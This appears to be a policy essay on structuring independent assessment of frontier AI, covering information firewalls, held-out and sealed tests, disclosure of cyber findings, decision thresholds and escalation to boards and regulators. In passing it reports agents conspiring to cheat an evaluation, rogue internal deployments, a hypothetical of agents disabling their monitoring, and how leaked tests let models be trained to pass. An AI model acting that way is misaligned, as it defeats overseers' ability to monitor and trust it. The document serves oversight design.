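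Nuclear and bank regulators both limit how long their staff stay at one company or site. The nuclear regulator moves resident inspectors after seven years at most, and the main regulator of national banks generally rotates the examiners who lead its teams at the largest banks after about five. AI assessors should probably move sooner, since nothing recognisably like the models they now assess existed seven years ago. Staggering the rotation would preserve some of their knowledge. If a team of six replaced two members every four months, each person would stay for a year, and four of the six would always have at least four months' experience at the company.

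Review by colleagues who work elsewhere also helps, because they haven't made friends at the developer and can ask why a draft has become gentler. Confidentiality makes this difficult. In the summer's monitoring review, the evidence stayed on devices that could not leave OpenAI's premises, so a colleague elsewhere could have read the report but not checked it. Apollo Research's general rule is to share sensitive information with as few people as practical, which is good security but leaves fewer people able to challenge a finding. One solution is to give a single senior colleague, based elsewhere, the same clearance as the embedded team. That person would visit before each report to compare the draft with the evidence, and would have no other dealings with the developer's staff.

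## Information firewalls

An information firewall is a rule or technical barrier that stops information held by one person or body from reaching another. Apollo's practice of sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical is a simple example. Oversight of frontier AI needs several kinds of firewall, because a single test result can reveal a trade secret, give away test questions, justify delaying a product, and show how to carry out an attack. The designers of these firewalls have to decide what information to keep from whom, and for how long.

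### Between rival developers

An assessor that works with several developers learns things about each that the others would like to know. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four weeks in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared confidential details of how they used and monitored them. In October and November, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, then an account of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, then a second review of the Anthropic report.

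METR's main protection is need-to-know access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes. They give it a codename, such as "playful-panda", and by default call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even among colleagues who know the company's name. They also work on a secret copy of METR's code, on devices that METR manages.

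New staff at METR rehearse answering awkward questions, because people can reveal a secret without stating it. METR's list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries that appear on the screen outside a meeting room and bets on public prediction markets. METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model. If they always said so when it was true, a listener could infer from a refusal to comment that they did have access.

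Two security incidents tested these arrangements. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server and used up about $600,000 in credits on public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the key gave the attackers none. In May, a bug in a public website accidentally exposed a METR database. It was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had put sensitive model data in it too. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had reached the data. Need-to-know access limited the damage in March, but it protects sensitive data only if people store that data in the right place.

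Assessors who work on a developer's premises can examine sensitive material without removing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what assessors take offsite, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and supervising them, though a supervisor also learns what they are looking for. The cooling-off periods between jobs deal with what assessors remember. For the most sensitive files, Brundage and colleagues mention the option of having an AI system read them and give the auditors only a summary. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which is difficult if the developer built the system that wrote it.

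The barrier between rivals makes it harder for the public to compare them. For its spring report, METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which of its confidential facts METR could publish. Companies could also have facts anonymised or withdraw without a public announcement. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Readers learned that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but not which company was least prepared to stop them. This approach protects trade secrets, but it also spares the weakest company some embarrassment that might have made it improve. A regulator could receive a version that names the companies.

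### Why competition law favours a go-between

Developers also need to warn each other about dangers. If one finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, the others should check theirs that week. But American competition law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as evidence of such an agreement or as a violation in itself. European law has similar limits.

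Sharing a technical warning carries little legal risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. The risk grows when companies discuss what each of them will do about the danger. Suppose three developers hold a call about the escaping agents and then all delay their next models by two months. They may have acted out of caution, but to outsiders the delay would look much like a cartel agreeing to restrict supply.

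A neutral intermediary can take a developer's warning, remove launch dates, prices and customers' names, and pass on the rest. Each company then decides alone how to respond. An average can still reveal one developer's results to another. If the intermediary reports that two developers' models had an average success rate of 30%, the developer whose model scored 20% can work out that its rival's scored 40%. With three developers, two would have to pool their figures to work out the third's.

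Until 2023, federal guidelines for health care described a relatively safe way for competitors to exchange data on prices and wages. A third party collected the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, with no provider contributing more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines, partly because it thought them too permissive on information sharing. Frontier AI has barely enough developers to meet the guidelines' standard, and a warning about a model may be useless after three months.

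Using an intermediary doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against oil companies accused of exchanging salary data, even though an outside consultant had helped compile it. An AI intermediary that relayed launch plans would create the same problem as a phone call between the companies. Legislators could clarify the law by exempting narrowly defined safety warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for cyber threats, though Congress gave it an expiry date.

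Breaking Defense (2026) describes the "trusted partners" in the White House's June executive order as selected from the private sector. These partners could gain a head start on their competitors. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises companies to weigh the competitive and intellectual property implications before they take part.

### Between test designers and developers

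A developer that knows what is on a test can train its model to pass it. Suppose an assessor has 200 dangerous requests, and a model complies with 60 of them, or 30%. Half of the requests then leak to the developer, including 30 that the model complied with, and the developer trains the model to refuse every leaked request. The model now complies with 30 of the 200, or 15%, and passes if the threshold is 20%. It still complies with 30% of the dangerous requests it hasn't seen.

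When an assessor tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the requests pass through the developer's computers and can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the assessor keeps secret. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), from a different field, strictly defines a "golden sample" as one whose holder is independent of every developer, uses it to estimate performance, and never releases it, even after the evaluation. The main worry there is whether anyone can afford to collect enough of these samples. AI assessors have the same problem, since skilled engineers need a long time to build a realistic practice network. They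 can save money by mixing old tests with a few new ones. In the example above, assessors would detect the leak if the model refused all the old requests but complied with 30% of the new ones.

If a test is secret, an assessor could change it after seeing the results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealed exams, with access limited to a small committee under conflict-of-interest rules and a published hash of the encrypted test files. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code. An assessor could publish the hash of its tests and its 20% threshold before the first attempt. An inspector could later recompute the hash to confirm that nothing had changed, though a match doesn't prove that the test was good or that nobody leaked it.

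Trask and colleagues go further and hide the test from the developer even while it runs. They use a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The chips also produce a signed record of the software that is running. The developer and the assessor each check this record against the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model, and the assessor the test questions, both encrypted. The software runs the test and releases only the result, to the party they chose beforehand.

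A pilot tested this approach with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety prompts that no model had processed before. Many of the paper's writers work at Google, and the paper openly describes how much the pilot still relied on trust in the company. The assessor could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, whereas the largest models need many machines. The pilot shows that two organisations will put real secrets into such a system, and the technology should improve.

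Even with a perfect enclave, the assessor must decide how much to tell the developer about any weakness found, because the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. A sensible compromise is to describe the kind of failure, share a few examples and never use those examples in testing again.

### Between assessors and people with a stake in the decision

A tester who knows that a company is about to launch a model may soften findings that could delay the launch. To prevent this, the head of the assessing organisation can negotiate the timetable and tell the testers only how many days they have. The testers then file a signed report with a third party before any minister, official or sales executive sees a draft. The developer's engineers can check the draft for mistakes, provided that the assessor keeps a record of any changes.

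The firewall should end once the testers file their report. The decision authority can then question them on the record without affecting findings they have already made. Until they file, everyone involved should log any contact about the conclusions. This rule would end informal reporting of the kind the White House has requested from officials at the American testing center.

Codenames could also help. A second reviewer could score the logs of "playful-panda" without knowing who developed the model or when the developer hoped to release it. Codenames would sometimes fail to hide this, since experienced testers can recognise a model from the way it writes, but they take almost no effort to use.

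No barrier can stop assessors from anticipating a developer's reaction, as METR and Redwood did when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack. In its spring exercise, METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It still pushed back less on redactions than it otherwise would have, to protect its relationships with them. A large organisation could have one group maintain those relationships and another write the conclusions, but that would be hard for an organisation as small as METR.

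### Between civilian assessors and security agencies

When a civilian assessor shows that a model can break into a network, it also produces something an intelligence agency might want to use. The agency knows which attacks foreign governments are attempting, which would help make the civilian tests more realistic. The barrier therefore has to let some information through in both directions.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend designing this "classified interface" before the first classified finding. A small, security-cleared group within the intelligence agencies would use threat intelligence to refine the tests but would not write them. Results would come in three tiers: an unclassified rating for the public, a confidential finding for the developer, and classified detail about the capability itself. They want the tiers in place from the first day because national security restrictions tend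 to expand when nobody has defined their limits.

In May 2026, CAISI, the US civilian testing center, announced agreements that allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may take part. Under the June executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, the government will share its classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted even wider access.

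Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing an attack method helps criminals. But a rating such as "exceeded the threshold" reveals no method and could have been made public. A workable rule would make ratings public by default and require a named official who withholds one to justify the decision in writing and set an expiry date. The rule should also state what agencies may do with results in the classified tier. Developers who give the government a model without safeguards for testing may not expect military planners to receive the results, and some would stop volunteering if that happened.

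### Between those who pay and the findings

The administrator of a pooled fund does not need to see an assessor's findings, but a developer that pays its own assessor has to read them to fix its model. The developer can still separate the staff who approve the assessor's invoices from those who receive the report.

Payment terms can also give the developer influence over the report. If the last $500,000 of a $2 million fee is due when the developer "accepts" the report, for example, the developer can withhold the money until the assessor changes the wording to suit it. The assessor should insist that the full fee be due no later than delivery of the report. Donors can similarly limit their influence by agreeing to see findings no earlier than the public does.

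### Tracing one cyber finding

In the earlier example, a model broke into a practice network in 12 of 40 attempts by using a flaw that the engineers had planted. Suppose instead that it got in through a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that hospitals and water companies use. The assessor now has two secrets to manage, the model's new ability and the flaw. The assessor might reasonably proceed as follows, with invented timings:

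| When | Who learns | What they receive | What the assessor withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The testers and one senior colleague | Everything, including the working attack | Nothing |
| Same day | The developer's head of security | Full logs of the attack | Tests the model has not yet taken |
| Same day | The maker of the software | The flaw and how to reproduce it | Which model found it |
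| Next day | The decision authority | A confidential finding: 12 of 40 attempts, against a threshold of 20% | The attack code |
| Next day | Security agencies, through cleared staff | Classified detail about the attack and the systems at risk | Unrelated trade secrets |
| Within a week | Other developers, through an intermediary | The kind of flaw and a way to test for the ability | The developer's name and launch date |
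| When a fix or workaround exists | Hospitals, water companies and other defenders | Instructions for protecting their systems | The attack code |
| Within 30 days | The public | The rating, the number of attempts and a list of what is missing | Technical detail, until most users have installed the fix |

The developer's head of security learns about the flaw early because copies of the model may already be running inside the company and could exploit the same flaw there. The developer's sales staff need to know only that the release date might change.

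The assessor should tell the software's maker about a flaw no later than it tells the security agencies. An agency that learns of a flaw first may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and the NSA serves as its secretariat. An agency has much less to gain from keeping a flaw secret if the assessor has already told the maker.

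Reaching thousands of hospitals and water companies requires a larger organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and two cybersecurity offices until 2 July to form a clearinghouse. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the clearinghouse will coordinate repairs and promote security updates among federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Speed matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the update fixed. The clearinghouse also gives the NSA early knowledge of flaws it might want to exploit, which is another reason for the assessor to contact the maker directly.

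A case from June shows what happens without a public tier. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quoted an anonymous official who gave a milder account, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. A short public rating could have settled whether the model had only found the vulnerabilities or also exploited them, without revealing where they were.

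### The wall before September 2001

Each barrier in this sequence could also block a warning. The best-documented example is "the wall" between American intelligence and criminal investigators before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The wall began as a reasonable attempt to prevent the misuse of surveillance powers. The Justice Department OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* recounts that presidents had abused their power to conduct surveillance without warrants. Congress responded in 1978 by requiring a special court to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. Courts interpreted the law to require that intelligence be the primary purpose of the surveillance, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants.

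In July 1995 the attorney general issued procedures that required intelligence sharing with prosecutors and regulated how it should happen. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost immediately. The Justice Department office that presented the FBI's surveillance warrant requests to the court made itself the sole gatekeeper, a role the procedures had not given it, and threatened to stop presenting the requests if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end their careers. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from surveillance under these warrants with criminal investigators, and later that they could share no intelligence at all. FAS's *The Wall*, a summary of a study by the commission's staff, notes that the 1995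 procedures did not apply to information from the CIA and the NSA.

The consequences appeared in the summer of 2001. On 11 June, FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* met two FBI analysts and a CIA analyst in New York. One of the FBI analysts had NSA reports linking a man named Khalid al Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility. The reports carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission, so she did not mention them. The CIA analyst knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but nobody asked him and he did not volunteer it. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

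In late August, the same FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, who became one of the 11 September hijackers. When an agent on the *Cole* case wanted to help, she told him that the wall kept him out because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy of her request. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had already approved passing its information to the *Cole* agent, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing case. The FBI instead gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed 30 days to begin it.

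The wall was only one cause. The CIA had failed to put Mihdhar on a watchlist in early 2000, and the FBI's computer systems made it hard for staff to find what colleagues already knew. The commission thought that with more resources and a different approach, investigators might have found him and an accomplice, but that they would also have needed luck. It called the term "the wall" misleading because several separate barriers had developed. The Patriot Act and a court ruling later removed the legal barrier, as The Washington Times (2004) reported.

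The written rules did less harm than people's beliefs about them, and the same could easily happen at an AI assessor. Suppose an engineer there sees one developer's agents disabling their monitoring and remembers a similar oddity in a rival's logs. Her contract may allow her to warn both companies. But if she isn't sure it does, and has heard of people losing their jobs for talking too freely, as three OpenAI researchers did in October, she will probably say nothing.

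### Exceptions, logs and gatekeepers

An emergency exception would let the assessor warn both companies first and explain herself afterwards. The contract could permit disclosure when she reasonably believes that serious harm is under way or likely within days. It should list whom she may tell, give her 24 hours to report the disclosure, and protect her if she acted in good faith but was wrong. Developers will want a narrow exception, because a broad one would let assessors reveal almost anything. But even a generous exception depends on someone recognising the emergency, and the FBI analyst who requested the search for Mihdhar marked it "Routine".

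Logs can show whether a barrier blocks too much. METR already records when confidential information leaks or nearly leaks. An assessor could keep a second list of occasions when someone held back information that a colleague, a developer or a defender might have needed. Once a quarter, a reviewer with access to every project could look for warnings that should have been shared more widely. Logs help only if somebody has to act on them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that the FBI and prosecutors were not sharing information as the 1995 procedures intended, yet the problem continued. A log of secrets is also a target for theft, so it should describe each item without reproducing it.

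A named gatekeeper gives a worried engineer someone to ask, but the history of the wall suggests caution, because a gatekeeper made the problem worse. The Justice Department office feared that the court would punish it for sharing too much, and faced no comparable penalty for sharing too little. An AI assessor should therefore judge its gatekeeper on both kinds of mistake, appoint a deputy to handle urgent questions when the gatekeeper is away, and set a deadline after which the engineer can go to a more senior person. Whoever asks a question should also get the answer directly and in writing. The *Cole* agent asked for a legal opinion on whether he could open a criminal case, and received it second-hand from the analyst who had misread the rules.

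Training can correct some of the overcaution. METR uses mock interviews to teach new staff to keep secrets under pressure. The same sessions could include a case in which the right response is to call someone, and could give staff that person's number.

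## How a finding becomes a decision

After the testers file their report, someone else has to decide what to do about it. Even if the assessor does everything right, nobody may be obliged to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that different parties hold the abilities to build, check and stop frontier AI, and that no structure connects them. Connecting them requires a usable report, a threshold that both sides know beforehand, a deadline, a public reply and a rule for what happens if no reply comes.

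### What the report must contain

A decision-maker who reads only that a model is "dangerous" can't tell which model is meant, what it was doing or who was supervising it. Kalkar and colleagues would have every finding state exactly what it covers. The assessor would record the exact version tested, the tools connected to it, its permitted uses, the safeguards in place and anything the review left out. The finding would not automatically apply to a new version or a different setting. In the practice-network example, the assessor would report that the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, how many steps it had each time, and that nobody tested it against a network with active defenders. Without the last point, an official might assume that the 30% success rate applies to hospital networks.

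The report should state the range of uncertainty, any requests that were refused, and what evidence would change the conclusion. Recommendations should go in a separate section so that an official can reject a proposed remedy without disputing the finding.

Assessors shouldn't go much further than this. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommends that international scientific reports on AI be policy-relevant but policy-neutral, so that they address the questions policymakers face without prescribing what to do. A success rate on a practice network isn't quite policy-relevant in this sense, because an official deciding on a release needs to know how likely the model is to cause harm, and how much.

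### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An authority can let a developer release a model now, or delay the release until the developer has added safeguards that would remove the risk. The assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals will try to use the model against a hospital network, and a 20% chance that an attempt would get past the existing safeguards. The test suggests a 30% chance that the attack would then succeed. Multiplying the three gives a 3% chance of serious harm.

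If the harm would cost $10 billion, the expected loss from releasing the model now is 3% of that, or $300 million. A delay is therefore worth it as long as it costs less than $300 million.

| Input | Illustrative figure | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that criminals try | 50% | The assessor, with help from security agencies |
| Chance that they get past the safeguards | 20% | The assessor |
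| Chance that the attack succeeds | 30% | The assessor, from the test |
| Share of the risk that a delay would remove | All of it | The assessor, after questioning the developer's engineers |
| Cost of the harm | $10 billion | Economists for the damage; the decision authority for the value of a life |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million or $400 million | The developer, with an outside check; the decision authority for whose losses count |
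| Weight given to harm compared with delay | Equal | The decision authority |

Evidence could show any of the assessor's inputs to be wrong, but the $10 billion depends partly on a judgment about how much a death should count. Suppose it consists of $3.5 billion in damage and 500 deaths valued at $13 million each, which is close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses when it weighs safety rules. An official who thought a death should count for twice as much would put the harm at $16.5 billion and the expected loss at $495 million. Even the $400 million delay would then be worth it, although nobody had learned anything new about the model.

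Weighting the losses equally is also a choice. The developer and its customers would bear the losses from a delay, but the patients had no say in the release, so an authority might reasonably give the patients' losses extra weight. It might also refuse to treat a 3% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $300 million, especially if a society could not recover from the harm. An assessor has no special expertise in these questions and was not elected or appointed to answer them.

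The factual inputs can also be uncertain. With only 40 attempts, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, which gives an expected loss of $180 million to $450 million. A loss at the bottom of that range would not justify even the cheaper delay, while one at the top would justify both. If the testers ran 160 attempts and the model again succeeded in 30%, the range would narrow to about $230 million to $380 million, enough to settle both cases. But more attempts would not improve the 50% and 20% estimates, which rest mostly on judgement. If the chance that criminals try were 25% instead of 50%, the expected loss would fall to $150 million and neither delay would be worthwhile. The report should therefore show how the assessor arrived at 3%, so that the authority can see which parts came from testing and which from judgement.

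The value of a delay depends on how much of the risk it removes, which is easy to overlook. If the new safeguards would cut the chance of harm from 3% to 1%, a delay would reduce the expected loss by only $200 million, and the cheaper delay would break even.

### Whether assessors can leave values to others

The philosopher Richard Rudner would have objected to the table's neat division. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An assessor who writes that a model "cannot carry out serious cyberattacks" has made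 this kind of judgement, perhaps without realizing it.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can inform many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, for example, and the scientist who tests it cannot set one standard of proof that suits both. The assessor who reports 3% is following Jeffrey's advice. Two authorities, one facing a $200 million delay and the other a $400 million delay, could use the same report and correctly reach opposite decisions.

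Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has still accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief amounts to accepting a further hypothesis about it. Even if Jeffrey was right, an assessor still has to decide when to stop testing and write the report, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

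Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that values can enter before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her cases, rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists who examined the same slides of their livers at different times disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless exposure, while calling it benign makes them more likely to allow a harmful one, and pathologists can't tell from the slide alone which mistake to risk.

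AI testers face borderline cases as well. Suppose that in four of the 28 failed attempts, the model reached the innermost machine but ran out of steps before retrieving the hidden text. Counting these as successes would raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, the chance of harm from 3% to 4%, and the expected loss from $300 million to $400 million, at which point the more expensive delay would break even.

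Douglas is right that reporting probabilities doesn't free assessors from value judgements. Jeffrey's advice to report them is still good practice, because it leaves the largest judgements, such as the value of a life, to someone accountable for them. For the smaller ones, testers can define success in their plan, and the decision authority can approve that definition before testing starts. If an unforeseen borderline case turns up, testers can report the number of successes with and without it.

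### Thresholds agreed in advance

The developer's 20% limit in the running example contains a value judgement. On the illustrative figures, a 20% success rate means a 2% chance of harm and an expected loss of $200 million. Whoever chose that limit in effect put the cost of a delay at $200 million. If a delay would cost $400 million, the matching limit would be 40%. The decision authority should therefore set the limit, or at least approve it, after the assessor has explained what the tests can measure.

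Agreeing on the threshold early prevents later bargaining and lets a developer plan its safeguards. The agreement should also name the consequence of exceeding it, such as "Above 20%, the developer may not release the model until a retest falls below it." This leaves much less to argue about than a promise to take high results seriously.

A model can pass or fail a threshold test by chance. With a limit of 20%, a model with a true success rate of 25% would score 20% or less, and so pass, in about 30% of 40-attempt tests. The authority could require the whole plausible range for the true rate to lie below 20%, which would allow no more than about three successes in 40. But then a model with a true rate of 10%, well below the limit, would fail more than half the time. Running more attempts reduces both kinds of mistake. When there is no time for more, the authority should decide which kind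 to tolerate, because this is Rudner's problem again.

A rule with a middle zone would handle this better than a single threshold. Three or fewer successes would clear the model, 13 or more would delay it, and anything in between would require another set of attempts. The 12 successes in the example would be just inside the middle zone. The number of further attempts should be fixed beforehand so that a developer can't keep asking for retests until it gets a lucky one.

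Thresholds cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. A test of whether a model can break into a network does not measure whether agents will conspire to cheat an evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Assessors therefore also need a way to raise serious concerns that no threshold covers.

### How other fields hand over findings

A 1983 US National Research Council report on regulating toxic chemicals, known as the Red Book, set the standard terms for turning findings into decisions. Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and risk management means deciding what to do about it. Congress had asked whether to move assessment from regulators to a separate institution. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct but advised against separate institutions, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other to interpret an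 estimate properly.

The Red Book called for agencies to write a detailed assessment and make it available to the public before deciding whether to regulate. The assessment would distinguish the scientific basis for its conclusions from the policy basis. The Red Book also recommended uniform guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence, such as how to estimate the danger of low doses to people from the effects of high doses on animals. AI regulators need similar guidelines for estimating what a model could do to a hospital from what it did to a test network. The Red Book supports something closer to two teams inside one agency, although it is sometimes cited in support of independent assessment bodies.

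The European Union separated risk assessment from decision-making after mad cow disease and other food scares had damaged trust in its regulators. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority has assessed risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. For genetically modified food, the Commission must draft a decision within three months of receiving the authority's opinion. It may depart from the opinion for legitimate reasons other than safety, but it must explain any departure.

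The EU's decision on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, remained political even though separate institutions assessed the chemical and decided whether to approve it. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority reported that it had found no critical areas of concern, though it listed several gaps in the data. National governments then voted twice without reaching the required majority for or against renewing the chemical's approval. Under the rule for such deadlocks, the choice passed to the European Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years shortly before the old one expired.

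The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. By law, the secretary of transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, saying whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons for any refusal. This duty makes a refusal visible, but it can't force anyone to spend money on a change. The board says that recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations, though expensive ones can take decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that stops a train automatically before a collision. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020.

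The organisation set up under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty gives even less of a verdict. It uses a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, most of them already operating, to look for signs of nuclear explosions. It sends member states the data and its own analysis, but each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Because every member can get the same data, no single government can suppress a finding. The treaty has not come into force. If it does, a state will be able to request an on-site inspection, and a 51-member council will have 96 hours to decide, with at least 30 votes needed to approve it.

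This arrangement suits evidence that many governments can check with their own experts, such as seismic records. AI oversight has few instruments that produce such evidence, and a developer would be unlikely to let dozens of governments examine its logs. But an assessor could still send the same evidence to more than one authority, so that no single official could quietly shelve it.

Some decision-makers also approve the text of the assessment. Pouget and colleagues describe how representatives of 195 governments go through the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, line by line. Governments that have agreed to every line find it harder to reject the conclusions later. But the full process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.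 An AI authority that could edit a finding before acting on it would also be tempted to compromise on its content, and would have far less time to agree on the text.

### The escalation ladder

The US transportation secretary must reply to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days, but no law requires an official to reply to a private AI assessor. If the developer ignores a finding, the assessor needs someone more senior to take it to. Charnock and colleagues propose that the assessor go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body.

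The first step, telling the developer, is the fastest. When METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours, apparently without any formal escalation procedure. It helps if the assessor knows whom to contact. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the EU's voluntary code must allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the owner manages the risk, and whoever has assurance checks that it is managed adequately. An assessor's finding should go to the owner, with a copy to someone who doesn't report to the owner.

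A senior employee who receives an awkward finding may have reasons to play it down, or too little influence to delay a launch. The board has enough influence, but it must be independent enough of management to use it. A government body can act when both have failed. Charnock and colleagues would let the assessor send it a largely unredacted report about a possible crime or an imminent threat. They acknowledge that developers may be less willing to invite assessors who can do this. While assessment remains voluntary, many agreements may therefore leave out reporting to government.

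Charnock and colleagues leave open what should trigger each step. Deadlines would make good triggers, since everyone can see when one has passed. For the finding of 12 successes in 40 attempts, an agreement might set these invented ones:

| When | Who receives the finding | What sends it further up |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A named senior employee | No written plan within five days, or a plan that the assessor considers inadequate |
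| Day 6 | The board's safety committee | No decision within a week, or a decision to release without a fix |
| Day 13 | The government body named in the agreement | Nothing further, but the body must publish a response within 30 days |
| At any time | All three at once | An attack under way or likely within days |

Charnock and colleagues note that assessors who visit only periodically may not discover an unfixed problem until the next visit. The agreement should therefore require the company to report on a fixed date whether it has kept to its plan, and should treat silence as a refusal. In Britain and America, the assessor's last resort would be a government body that, like the assessor, can only advise and could not stop a release.

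The developer should also answer in public. Charnock and colleagues want it to publish which recommendations it will adopt and when, why it is declining any others, and regular progress reports. A company can satisfy this with vague language. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful test for vagueness, which requires an answer to include a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system, which someone must have already used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

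Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the company record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the decision could still be reversed. The public would see who made the decision, but only an outside supervisor would see who objected, so that junior staff could disagree safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, because people judged only by results learn to avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. Naming an individual could still produce a scapegoat for a collective failure, which they try to prevent by having the review cover the institution as well as the person.

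### Qualified alerts in the European Union

The EU has put a version of the ladder into law. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The "concrete identifiable risk" ground can cover a danger for which nobody has set a threshold.

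The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least 31 of the 60 members, a simple majority, to support an alert. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Once it is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The Office can delay the start of that period by asking for more information.

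The panel may struggle to gather evidence for an alert. It cannot itself demand documents from a developer. A member working on a particular task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, but the member needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the Office can refuse. If the documents arrive, only that member and the colleagues appointed to help, normally two, may read them. Most of the 31 people who vote for an alert might therefore have to rely on what three colleagues can tell them about confidential evidence.

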